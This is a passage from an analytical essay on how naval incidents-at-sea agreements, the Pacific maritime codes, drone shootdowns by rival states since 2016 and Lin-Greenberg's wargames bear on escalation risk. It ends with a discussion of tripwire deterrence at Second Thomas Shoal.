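The navies never agreed on fixed distances, because the Soviet side wanted numbers and the American side insisted on general standards of conduct. Moscow gave way in 1972 on the understanding that the matter could be raised again, and a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining about the omission in 2016. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks the Russians may now have a point about aircraft. American captains have a duty to defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent", but nobody has said at what distance a jet coming in low at 500 knots demonstrates it. A fixed distance would be easier to apply quickly than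 "well clear", but a harasser would also know exactly how close he could come.

The attaché channel and the yearly meeting are for use after an encounter, and nothing in the agreement works within the few minutes that a captain may have. If the agreement helps during an encounter, it is because both captains already have their orders and know roughly what the other has been told.

### How much did incidents fall, and why?

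Winkler's history, as McKinney summarises it, shows that incidents became far fewer and less severe after 1972. Pedrozo (2012) writes that for forty years the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and ship handling when the two sides' forces met. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Firm numbers are harder to find. In another review of *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart says that Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters, but that total does not show how the yearly rate changed. Some encounters also go unreported. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its commands that they were under-reporting encounters with Russian forces, and that this weakened the American position at the yearly review.

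The agreement may also not deserve all the credit. Redden and Saunders note that incidents dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before the agreement existed, partly because of American complaints. Incidents rose again in 1970. The agreement then coincided with détente, and two governments that wanted better relations might have restrained their captains without it.

The years of bad relations are a better test of the agreement. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and the agreement held. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then got in the way of the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the INCSEA procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, the American fleet commander,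 remembered the message as "Cut it out," and said "they did." Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, adds that the Soviet delegation was notably conciliatory at the next review.

Lehman described something similar in 1983. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the yearly meeting and it stopped. The Soviets objected to how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. A warmer political climate does not easily explain why a particular practice stops after a complaint, especially in 1983, when relations were poor.

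Almost all of this testimony is American. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed nearly everyone important on the American side but used almost no Russian sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers thought they had been in the wrong or had just decided the harassment was no longer worthwhile. On this evidence, the agreement probably did a fair amount to keep incidents down in the later 1970s and 1980s. It is harder to tell how much it contributed to the first steep drop.

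### Keeping it among sailors

Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel led the American delegation to the first review, in Washington in May 1973. He told his team not to posture, brag or try to learn secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right. He said both sides could see "the foolishness of the games of chicken". When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where the Soviet delegation's luggage was, which the airline had lost, Weinel said the Americans had not finished searching it. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people that Weinel was an honest man.

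Chai attributes the agreement's success partly to simple rules, careful preparation, a shared professional culture and the absence of publicity. A foreign ministry that receives a protest has to consider the next summit and who will leak the protest. Meeting privately with photographs and track charts, two admirals could admit that a captain had behaved badly without conceding anything about Vietnam or Afghanistan. The Soviet Navy also had a selfish reason to keep the meetings going. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought that dealing directly with the US Navy set the Soviet Navy apart from the other Soviet services.

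The agreement came under strain in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April, the Americans counted eight Soviet violations against the USS Harlan County, which was watching an anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review in Moscow. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts how a Pentagon legal adviser talked his superiors out of it by arguing that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that a postponement might let Moscow claim the Americans had breached the agreement. The delegation went but declined the lavish outings. This annoyed the Soviet hosts, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

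### The Black Sea, 1988

INCSEA applies on the high seas. It provides much less guidance when one side thinks the other is inside its territory, which was the whole dispute off the Crimean coast.

Under the law of the sea, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a state's territorial waters, provided they do not spy, exercise weapons or otherwise threaten the state. Soviet rules of 1983 limited innocent passage by foreign warships to certain routes, none of which were in the Black Sea. Aceves (1993) explains in *Diplomacy at Sea* that the English version of the relevant treaty article let a coastal state restrict routes only for the safety of navigation, while the Russian version could also be read to allow restrictions whenever the state thought them necessary. The United States was sending warships through contested waters around the world so that its silence would not count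 as consent. In 1986 the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron spent about two hours in Soviet waters off Crimea. Soviet officials hinted afterwards that the next ships to do this might be fired on.

The same two ships returned on 12 February 1988. At 9:46 local time a Soviet frigate, the Bezzavetnyi, radioed the Caron that Soviet ships had orders to prevent a violation, and that the "extreme measure is to strike your ship with one of ours". The Caron replied that it was engaged in innocent passage. Ten minutes later the Yorktown received a similar warning. At about 10:02 a smaller frigate, the SKR-6, bumped the Caron near the stern and scraped some paint. About a minute later the Bezzavetnyi came within fifty feet of the Yorktown and turned into it. The impact tore away the frigate's anchor and damaged two of the cruiser's anti-ship missiles. Neither side fired, no one was hurt,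 and both American ships held their course and left Soviet waters before noon.

The Caron reported an INCSEA violation. The action was deliberate, and the Central Intelligence Agency judged the next day that Soviet leaders had almost certainly approved it, perhaps expecting that minor collisions would look "firm but measured". A Soviet officer recalled that there was no thought of using weapons and that Americans stood on deck smiling and taking pictures. Both sides seem to have understood the limits. Still, the plan involved steering one warship into another that was carrying live missiles, and the collision wrecked two of the missiles.

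At the INCSEA review that summer, a Soviet admiral called such operations "unnecessarily provocative". According to McKinney, the chief American delegate, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. Military negotiations then produced the 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which covered lasers, interference with command networks and accidental border crossings, but expressly left navigation rights unchanged. Separate legal negotiations settled the dispute. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the two foreign ministers signed a common interpretation that gave warships the right of innocent passage without notice or permission. The State Department then told Moscow that the United States had no further reason to assert this right in Soviet waters.

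Aceves considers this a success for the American operations, because the State Department believed that the Soviets negotiated seriously only after the collisions. McKinney emphasizes the bargain, in which Moscow conceded the principle and Washington stopped asserting it provocatively. Either way, INCSEA gave the navies a place to discuss the bumping, but ending it required an agreement on the underlying claim.

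### The Pacific versions

Eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Pacific states have several overlapping but weaker arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who takes part, and how firmly | Coast guards | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCA, 1998 | US and Chinese defence ministries, bound to consult but given no detailed rules | No rules for them | Did not prevent the clashes of 2001 and 2009; Beijing suspended the talks in 2022 |
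| CUES, 2014 | 21 navies, voluntary | Not covered | Navies use it routinely, but it has no means of settling disputes |
| US-China memorandum, 2014, with air annex, 2015 | The two militaries, voluntary | Not covered | USS Decatur, 2018; many risky intercepts in 2021–23 |
| China-Japan mechanism, 2018 | The two defence ministries and their forces | Not covered | Fighter radar incident, December 2025 |

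The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) copied INCSEA's regular meetings but not its rules. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans came to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese came to discuss whether American surveillance should be there at all. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Military contacts stopped for more than a year. In 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the survey ship USNS Impeccable, and the crew of a trawler tried to snag its towed sonar with a grappling hook. China suspended the MMCA talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The Pentagon's lawyer had advised against this kind of suspension in 1980. The talks resumed in 2024.

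The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) supplies some of the missing rules. Pacific navies adopted it in Qingdao, China, in April 2014, after more than a decade of drafts. It gives naval ships and aircraft standard radio phrases and signals, and advises commanders not to aim guns or fire-control radars at others or shine lights at their bridges. It does not bind any navy. An earlier version explicitly left disputes to the states concerned and ruled out arbitration by the forum behind the code.

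The US-China memorandum of November 2014 applied much the same rules to encounters between the two countries' warships. An annex of September 2015 extended the memorandum to military aircraft. It covers safe separation and radio contact, and asks aircrew to avoid rude language and gestures. It also provides for a yearly assessment of incidents under the MMCA, which is the closest equivalent to the INCSEA review.

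All of these were in force on 30 September 2018, when the destroyer USS Decatur sailed within 12 nautical miles of Gaven Reef, a Chinese-held outpost in the Spratly Islands, to challenge China's claims there. The Chinese destroyer Lanzhou approached, warned the Decatur by radio to change course, and crossed about 45 yards ahead of its bow. The Decatur turned to avoid a collision. The US Navy called the manoeuvre unsafe and unprofessional. China's defence ministry said the Lanzhou had identified the American ship and warned it off in accordance with the law.

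Neither captain seems to have misunderstood anything. The radio worked, both crews knew the rules, and each ship was doing what its government wanted. The incident closely resembles the one in 1988, but an agreement like the one at Jackson Hole would be harder to reach. The United States never disputed that the Crimean coast was Soviet, only what foreign warships could do near it. Several governments dispute who owns Gaven Reef, so a similar agreement would require China to concede much more than its interpretation of the law of the sea.

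China and Japan spent about a decade negotiating their maritime and aerial communication mechanism, which took effect in June 2018. It provides for yearly meetings, direct contact between ships and aircraft on agreed frequencies, and a hotline between the defence ministries. It does not define where it applies, because the two governments could not agree on how to treat the waters and airspace around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japan's defence ministry said that on 6 December 2025 fighters from the Chinese carrier Liaoning twice directed their radar at Japanese fighters south-east of Okinawa. China accused the Japanese aircraft of harassing its training.

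The absence of coast guards is a serious gap, since they and the militia do most of the blocking and ramming at disputed reefs. The ordinary collision regulations apply to every vessel on the high seas, including trawlers, but they do not cover simulated attacks or provide for a yearly meeting at which one side can show the other its photographs. Coast guards can be included, since the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities (United Nations, 1990) expressly covers the US Coast Guard and the Soviet Border Troops, who patrolled the Soviet coast. Taiwan belongs to none of the Pacific arrangements. Chai, an officer in its navy, proposed a version for the Taiwan Strait that might extend to all government vessels, but doubted that Beijing and Taipei would negotiate one soon.

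### Rules against a deliberate risk

Redden and Saunders make the main objection to relying on such agreements. Even in 2012, before the newer codes, they thought the existing rules were sufficient to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Chinese crews followed the rules most of the time but broke them selectively near China's coast to make American surveillance riskier. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side raises the risk of an accident and waits for the other to back down. Following a safety rule would mean giving up that leverage. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* similarly argues that codes will not prevent these encounters without a political compromise, though it says a binding agreement would be of some use because it would force the two governments to face their different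 readings of the law.

Pedrozo goes further in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* and opposes any such agreement. He argues that Washington and Moscow both wanted freedom of navigation, whereas the American and Chinese interpretations of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. He also thinks an agreement would give China's navy a standing it had not earned. That argument is much weaker now, because the Chinese navy is much larger than it was in 2012.

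Russia's recent conduct supports the objection. The two navies were still holding INCSEA consultations in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021), but Russian aircraft had been making close passes for years. In 2017, one flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter at a height of 300 feet. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* calls American reliance on the agreement a losing effort in a game of chicken.

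But much of the harassment of the 1960s was policy too. Soviet captains repeatedly entered carrier formations on purpose, and Chai calls such incidents a variation on gunboat diplomacy. INCSEA still reduced them, because each side could harass the other's ships and aircraft in return and neither wanted a war over a minor collision. Rules can also help during a deliberate confrontation, since two ships that are 45 yards apart on purpose can still collide by accident. The rules give crews a common radio channel and agreed signals, and make it harder for a government to pass off an intended act as a young officer's mistake.

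The reply therefore depends on whether China comes to feel as exposed as the Soviet Union did. Redden and Saunders thought this might happen within 10 to 15 years, as China's navy went further from home. The early signs were poor. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The American and Chinese presidents met that November and agreed to resume military talks, and American officials soon reported far fewer risky intercepts. Pilots' skills would not have improved that much in a few months, so someone had presumably told them to stop. The earlier flying was therefore probably policy, as the objection holds, and Beijing could change it when it saw a reason to.

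## Drones seized or destroyed by rival states since 2016

INCSEA and the Pacific codes cover how crews should behave around each other, but a drone has no crew aboard. Since 2016, China has seized an American drone from the water, Iran has shot one down, and a Russian fighter has wrecked another. The United States did not carry out military strikes over these three losses, although it came within minutes of doing so in 2019. Wargames and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggest that the absence of a crew is a large part of the reason. But they also suggest that people are quicker to launch drones than crewed aircraft and quicker to shoot them down, so the overall effect on the risk of war is unclear.

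### A glider off Subic Bay, 2016

On 15 December 2016 the USNS Bowditch, an American survey ship with a civilian crew, was collecting two uncrewed underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders measure salinity, temperature and the speed of sound in seawater, which affects how well sonar works. Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* reports that a Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of the gliders. The Americans asked for it back by radio. The Pentagon said that the Chinese crew acknowledged the call, ignored the request, and announced as they left that they were returning to normal operations.

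The United States made a formal diplomatic protest, the South China Morning Post reported, and the Pentagon demanded the glider's immediate return in a statement (2016). China soon promised to return it, according to SubicNewsLink's *China seizes US naval probe off Subic Bay* (2016). China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up in case it endangered shipping. Before the handover, Donald Trump, then president-elect, tweeted that China should keep the glider. On 19 December a Chinese navy ship returned it to the destroyer USS Mustin, near where China had seized it.

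The Chinese explanation was implausible, since the Bowditch's crew was nearby and asking for the drone back, but it gave both governments a way to end the matter in four days. China could not have explained seizing a crewed boat this way. Crewed aircraft are also harder to return quickly. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, China held the 24 Americans aboard for eleven days. That dispute also ended without force, though, so governments can show restraint even when a crew is involved.

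### Ten minutes from a strike, 2019

The US Navy drone that Iran shot down in June 2019 was a much bigger loss. It was an RQ-4A, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft that cost about $130 million, and it was watching the Strait of Hormuz after a series of attacks on tankers that Washington blamed on Iran. U.S. Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, put the shootdown at 23:35 GMT on 19 June, or 4:05 the next morning in Iran (*U.S. Central Command Statement*, 2019). U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019) said the missile came from near Goruk, on the Iranian coast.

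The United States and Iran disagreed about where the drone had been. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CENTCOM* quotes an American general who placed it 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land, outside Iran's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres). Iran's foreign minister published coordinates about 13 kilometres offshore, inside those waters. Iran also said it had sent radio warnings, while the Americans called the attack unprovoked.

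An Iranian commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that an American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone and that his forces had chosen not to shoot at it. Trump, by then president, said publicly that he appreciated this. If Hajizadeh was telling the truth, Iran targeted the drone because it had no crew.

That evening Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile sites. Preparations were well under way when he called off the strikes, according to a New York Times report cited in Naval Today's *CENTCOM releases video of US Navy BAMS-D shoot down* (2019). Trump said he stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due because a general told him that about 150 people would die, which he considered "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". His national security adviser, John Bolton, who was appalled by the reversal, later wrote that the casualty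 estimate had come from a White House lawyer. The United States attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

Iran's shootdown of a US drone in June 2019 is the most direct evidence that the absence of a crew can restrain a leader. Before calling off retaliatory strikes, Trump told reporters that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". But he knew the drone was uncrewed when he approved the strikes, and he changed his mind because of the number of Iranians who would die. He also had most of a day to decide. With only a few minutes, or if a weapon had already returned fire, he might have considered the casualty estimate too late.

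### A bent propeller over the Black Sea, 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a propeller-driven surveillance and attack drone, over the Black Sea. US European Command said the drone was in international airspace. It said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times, and that one hit its propeller at 7:03 Central European Time. The drone's operators then brought it down in the sea. The Pentagon said the fighters had been near the drone for 30 to 40 minutes.

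Russia denied any contact. Its defence ministry said that the drone had been flying towards the Russian border with its transponder off, in an area Russia had closed because of its war in Ukraine, and had lost control while turning sharply. Two days later the United States released video from the drone. It showed one fighter spraying fuel and then a second, closer pass. The picture broke up during that pass and returned about a minute later, showing one bent propeller blade. The video makes the Russian account very hard to believe, but it does not show the collision, and the drone had no crew to describe it.

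The United States summoned the Russian ambassador on the day of the collision. The next day the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone, as did their top military officers. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, said that the harassment was clearly intentional but that he did not know whether the collision was. The Russian pilot probably caused the collision by accident, since it endangered his own aircraft, but the Russians took the risk deliberately, much as Soviet pilots had around American carriers before 1972.

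The United States kept flying drones over the Black Sea, though news reports said it moved the routes further south. Russia gave the pilots awards. In July 2023, Russian fighters damaged American MQ-9s over Syria by dropping flares on them. Russian commanders had seen little reason to stop, though it is hard to prove that American restraint in March encouraged the use of flares in July.

### The same shootdown with and without a crew

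All three incidents ended without an American attack, but the politics of each were different, and we can't know how the United States would have responded in 2019 if the aircraft had carried a crew. The closest natural comparison is from October 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed over its border. Moscow denied losing one. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

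In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this difference under controlled conditions. In autumn 2017 he recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre, with nobody playing the enemy, and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

In the invented scenario, Dakastan, an American ally, is in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a crewed aircraft with similar uses, and that all four Americans aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

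The four teams that lost a drone preferred protests, possible sanctions, a higher state of alert and shows of force, and none recommended military strikes. They also joked about the loss, with one player asking where to bury the survivors and another wanting to send Katunia a bill. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and a player on one of them said, "The gloves are off." Two of these teams also planned to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

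Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical significance. Still, the result would be fairly unlikely by chance. If three of the seven teams would have struck regardless of what they lost, a random draw would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group.

Despite the jokes, three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak. One team planned to send fighters to escort later drones and to threaten force if Katunia fired again. The escorts would put pilots back into the next incident. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), reports that another team first agreed to bomb the missile site but then settled for a show of force.

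A bigger problem with treating the games as a test of drones against crewed aircraft is that they compared a lost drone with four dead Americans, while crews survive many grey-zone encounters. A survey described in the dissertation separates the loss of a crewed aircraft from the death of its crew. Lin-Greenberg asked 78 officers how to respond when a militarily strong regional power shoots down an American aircraft. The share choosing an airstrike on the missile site was 57% if the pilot died, 32% if the Americans rescued the pilot, 26% if the rival captured the pilot and 21% if the aircraft was a drone. Each group had about 20 officers, so the gap between the rescued-pilot and drone results is two people.

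Lin-Greenberg's larger survey of the American public found a clearer distinction. Against a strong rival, about 6% wanted an airstrike after the loss of a drone, 15% after the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot was rescued, and 24% when the pilot died. A later survey of 158 officers also found milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. The presence of a crew therefore seems to matter in itself, but the severity of officers' responses increases most when someone dies.

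All the players were working for the United States, which has many drones to spare. They were also planners, whereas a president made the decision in 2019. The Predator in the game cost a little over $4 million and was near retirement, so a player could call it "a mostly disposable asset". The Navy's RQ-4A cost more than thirty times as much, and the American government came closer to a strike over it than any of the drone teams did. Lin-Greenberg expects a country to lose patience if a rival keeps shooting down its drones, and to lose it sooner if its fleet is small.

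### More flights and more shootdowns

Restraint after a loss matters less if drones make losses much more common. In a 2023 brief, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) raised the danger that drones make leaders readier to use force. Lin-Greenberg acknowledged this danger in a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*.

His dissertation tested this too. Seven wargame teams had to choose which aircraft to send to photograph a suspected training camp just across the Katunian border, after Katunia had threatened to act against anything that came near. Six teams sent only the Predator drone. The seventh also sent the crewed aircraft, partly because it thought Katunia would hesitate to shoot at people. One player suggested using the drone as "bait to test adversary reactions." Every team had a drone available, so the exercise cannot show that any team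 would have decided against the mission without one.

Lin-Greenberg surveyed groups of officers about an attack on a chemical weapons plant, keeping the chance of success and the risk of enemy fire the same. Among the officers, support for going ahead was 63% with drones, 31% with bombers and 8% with ground troops. The public barely distinguished between the three. In another scenario, an armed aircraft approached a coalition base in the Middle East without answering its radio, and 51% of the officers were willing to shoot it down if it was a drone, compared with 10% if it had a pilot on board.

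Iran, too, seems to have been more willing to send drones over Pakistan than crewed aircraft. It had hundreds of crewed aircraft but rarely sent them across that border. After building up a fleet of drones, it sent several across in 2017, and Pakistan shot one down. But Iran may also have had new reasons to conduct surveillance there.

The same tendencies appear in a 2016 CNAS survey, which predates Lin-Greenberg's games. CNAS says that for each scenario, half the respondents read about a drone and half about a crewed aircraft. The scenarios covered sending an aircraft into a contested area, shooting down another country's aircraft there, and responding when a rival shot down one's own. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence, published the main figures.

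These surveys allow a comparison of the two effects. The last row of the table multiplies the three shares as if each were the probability of one step between launching an aircraft and a retaliatory strike. CNAS asked about retaliation with force in general, while the figures for Lin-Greenberg's officers are for an airstrike and, in the crewed case, assume the pilot was killed.

| Step | CNAS, drone | CNAS, crewed | Officers, drone | Officers, crewed |
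|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the aircraft | 70% | 38% | 63% | 31% |
| Shoot down the rival's aircraft | 71% | 58% | 51% | 10% |
| Retaliate for a shootdown | 23% | 67% | 21% | 57% |
| All three | 11% | 15% | 7% | 2% |

On the CNAS figures, drones are slightly safer, but a state that flew them about 30% more often than those answers imply would lose the whole advantage. On the officers' figures, drones are several times worse, because so few officers would fire on a crewed intruder. Neither product is a forecast, since survey respondents are not governments and the officers' three questions came from three different scenarios. But the arithmetic shows that drones can raise the overall risk even if states show restraint after a shootdown, and the surveys do not settle whether they do.

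Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead to more confrontations, but that most stay small. He defends this view at length in a later book, *The Remote Revolution*, and told MIT News that "these confrontations are not necessarily escalating." This is a reasonable reading of the cases up to 2023, but it doesn't establish how many small confrontations two states can have before one escalates. He has also written most of the later work supporting it.

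### The Gulf in 2026

On 3 February 2026, an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone flying towards the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea, about 500 miles from Iran's coast. US Central Command said the drone had kept coming despite attempts to turn it away and that its intent was unclear. The Iranian news agency Tasnim reported only that Iran had lost contact with a drone on a surveillance flight. No American was hurt, and the two governments held talks in Oman three days later.

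The shootdown did not escalate. The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, but the drone seems to have played no real part in it. The carrier was there because Washington was already threatening Iran, and their dispute was mainly over Iran's nuclear programme.

The incidents that followed, during a shaky ceasefire, fit the restraint argument less well. On 30 and 31 May, American forces struck radars and drone control sites on Qeshm Island and at Goruk, from which Iran had fired on the RQ-4 seven years earlier. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) attributed the strikes to "aggressive Iranian actions that included the shootdown of a U.S ...". A team that lost an MQ-1 in Lin-Greenberg's games had agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", but here the United States used force partly because it had lost one.

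The drone was only part of the reason for the American strikes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Iran was choking off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the strikes also destroyed two attack drones that CENTCOM said were threatening ships. The two countries had been at war weeks earlier, so they also had less to lose by shooting. The strikes show that a government with other reasons to retaliate may do so even when the drone it lost had no crew.

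A week later, on 8 June, an American Apache helicopter went down over the strait. US officials said it had collided with an Iranian drone, and investigators had not yet established whether the collision was deliberate, according to The Week's *Even as they exchange blows, Washington and Tehran are trying to keep* (2026). Iran's government called it an accident. On 9 June, before investigators had settled the question, the United States struck air defences, drone control stations and radars near the strait. CENTCOM's *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran’s Attack on Apache* (2026) called the strikes a proportional response to recent attacks on American forces and merchant ships. Iran replied with a large barrage of missiles and drones and began to review whether to continue the peace talks.

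If Iran's account of the collision is correct, an accident involving a drone led to an exchange of fire within a day. This happened in the aftermath of a war, whereas a reef dispute would start with less tension. The wargames covered only how a state responds to losing a drone, and here the drone had brought down an aircraft with people aboard. The same could happen at a disputed shoal, where most of the vessels a drone might hit have crews.

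### Who was steering

In most of these incidents, a person was controlling the drone remotely. The main exception was the glider off Subic Bay, which had just finished a pre-programmed survey route, according to a second Pentagon statement (2016) issued when China returned it. But the glider was unarmed and could hardly have hurt anyone. So none of the incidents from 2016 to 2023 shows how a government would react if a rival's software had chosen to fire or to block a ship.

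The closest evidence comes from another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which an armed Katunian aircraft heads for an American-used airbase without answering its radio. The three teams facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a pilot who was lost, defecting or flying with a broken radio. They planned to intercept and escort the jet before considering anything worse. The four teams facing a drone mostly assumed that it had come on purpose, and tended to skip the warning shots. One of these teams asked whether the drone might be lost or malfunctioning and decided to telephone the Katunian government, but expected to have to act before it got an answer. A drone with a lost link is in much the same position as a pilot with a broken radio, and is more likely than a defector to appear over a disputed reef. On this evidence, defenders would be less patient with the drone than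 with a crewed aircraft.

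## Second Thomas Shoal and tripwire deterrence

Small garrisons have long deterred attacks by standing in the way, a job to which drones are poorly suited. About ten Filipino sailors and marines do this from a wrecked ship at Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the Spratly Islands that China also claims. They could not hold the reef against the Chinese ships around it, but the Philippine government hopes that China will leave them alone because killing them might draw in the United States, which has a defence treaty with the Philippines. This makes them a tripwire, though an unusual one, since none of them is American.

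### A wrecked ship with a crew

Second Thomas Shoal is about 105 nautical miles west of the Philippine island of Palawan and about 20 from Mischief Reef, which China occupied in 1995 and later turned into a large base. In May 1999 the Philippine Navy ran the BRP Sierra Madre, an American-built landing ship from the Second World War, onto the shoal and left it there. The hull has rusted through in places, but the navy never decommissioned the ship, so it is still legally a warship. Beijing complains that Manila has repeatedly promised to tow it away. Xinhua's *China Coast Guard monitors latest Philippine resupply activity at Ren'ai Jiao* (2026), which uses the Chinese name for the shoal, contains the most recent such complaint. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in 2023 that he knew of no such promise and that, if one existed, he rescinded it.

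The crew depends on boats for food and water that have to get past the China Coast Guard. On 17 June 2024, Philippine navy special forces tried to deliver supplies in two inflatable boats. Chinese crews in more than eight motorboats rammed and boarded them. According to the Philippine military, the Chinese carried axes, knives and hammers, slashed the boats, smashed navigation equipment and took rifles the Filipinos had packed in cases. One Filipino sailor lost his right thumb. The Filipinos did not shoot. The Philippine military chief called the incident piracy, while China's foreign ministry called its crews professional and restrained.

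Philippine officials then took several days to agree on how to describe the clash. On 21 June the president's executive secretary, Lucas Bersamin, said it was "probably a misunderstanding or an accident" and that the government was not ready to class it as an armed attack, which would trigger the treaty. Three days later the defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, said it was neither a misunderstanding nor an accident. Marcos agreed that the Chinese had acted deliberately and illegally, but noted that no arms were involved.

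The Philippines never invoked the treaty. Nobody had died or opened fire, and a formal request would have forced Washington either to confront China over an injured hand or to show that the treaty covered less than Manila hoped.

### A deal that each side reads differently

In July 2024 China and the Philippines reached a provisional understanding on supplies. *Philippines Says China Blocked Sea Mission, First Since 2024* (Venzon, 2026) reports that the Philippines had completed 15 missions under it without incident by August 2026. The understanding seems to have lasted partly because each government could describe it differently at home, and a smooth delivery fits both descriptions. According to Interaksyon's *Philippines says China shoal deal needs no permission for resupply* (2026), the Philippine foreign ministry insists that the missions need no Chinese permission, that China may not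 board or inspect the boats, and that Manila has conceded no sovereignty. In *China Coast Guard thwarts Philippine illegal resupply attempt around Ren'ai Jiao* (Fan, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts say that Manila must report each mission in advance and that China may block any it has not approved.

The first violence at the shoal in two years came on 20 July 2026, during an encounter unrelated to resupply. A Chinese coast guard inflatable carrying eight people approached the Sierra Madre and circled while they took pictures. Filipino sailors in two rubber boats asked it to back away. The Philippine military said the Chinese then struck a sailor repeatedly on the head with a wooden baton (ABC News, *Philippines condemns Chinese coast guard for injuring Filipino sailor*, 2026). China's coast guard said the Filipinos had rammed its boat and attacked its crew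 with paddles and poles (Ynet, *Chinese coast guard hits Philippine sailor in South China Sea clash*, 2026). Each government summoned the other's ambassador, and the United States condemned China's "dangerous and aggressive actions" (IANS, *US condemns China over shoal confrontation*, 2026).

The Philippines evacuated the injured the next morning, and Beijing used even this to assert its authority. The China Coast Guard's *Statement by Spokesperson for the CCG on the Transfer of the Injured* (2026) said that China had "permitted" the transfer, checked the boats and monitored the whole process.

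On 24 September, Chinese coast guard and navy vessels stopped a supply mission, the first publicly known obstruction since the understanding. Nobody was hurt. MarineLink's *Chinese Coast Guard Monitors Philippine Vessel Resupplying in South China Sea* (2026) reports that on 19 October Manila summoned the Chinese ambassador over remarks that it took as a threat of force. The ambassador disputed that reading. Two days later the Philippines delivered supplies again, and Xinhua reported that China had approved the delivery. The arrangement survived its first known failure, but China has shown that it can stop supply missions when it wants to.

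### How a weak force can deter

The classic account of tripwires is Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). The United States then kept about 7,000 soldiers in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany, where the Soviet army could easily have overrun them. Schelling asked what these soldiers could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would put so much American pride and reputation at stake that the fighting could not stop there.

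A garrison can deter through what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance." The garrison in Berlin could deter Soviet leaders if they thought a fight there might get out of hand, even if they doubted that an American president would choose a nuclear war over the city. A threat to start a catastrophic war over a small encroachment is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be mad, but two armies might more plausibly stumble into one after the first deaths, without anyone choosing it. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets more slippery further down, where neither side knows exactly when it will fall.

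The challenger's side of this can be put as a simple condition. Let G be what it would gain by taking the outpost, L what it would lose in a wider war, and p the chance that taking the outpost leads to such a war. It advances if

G > p × L

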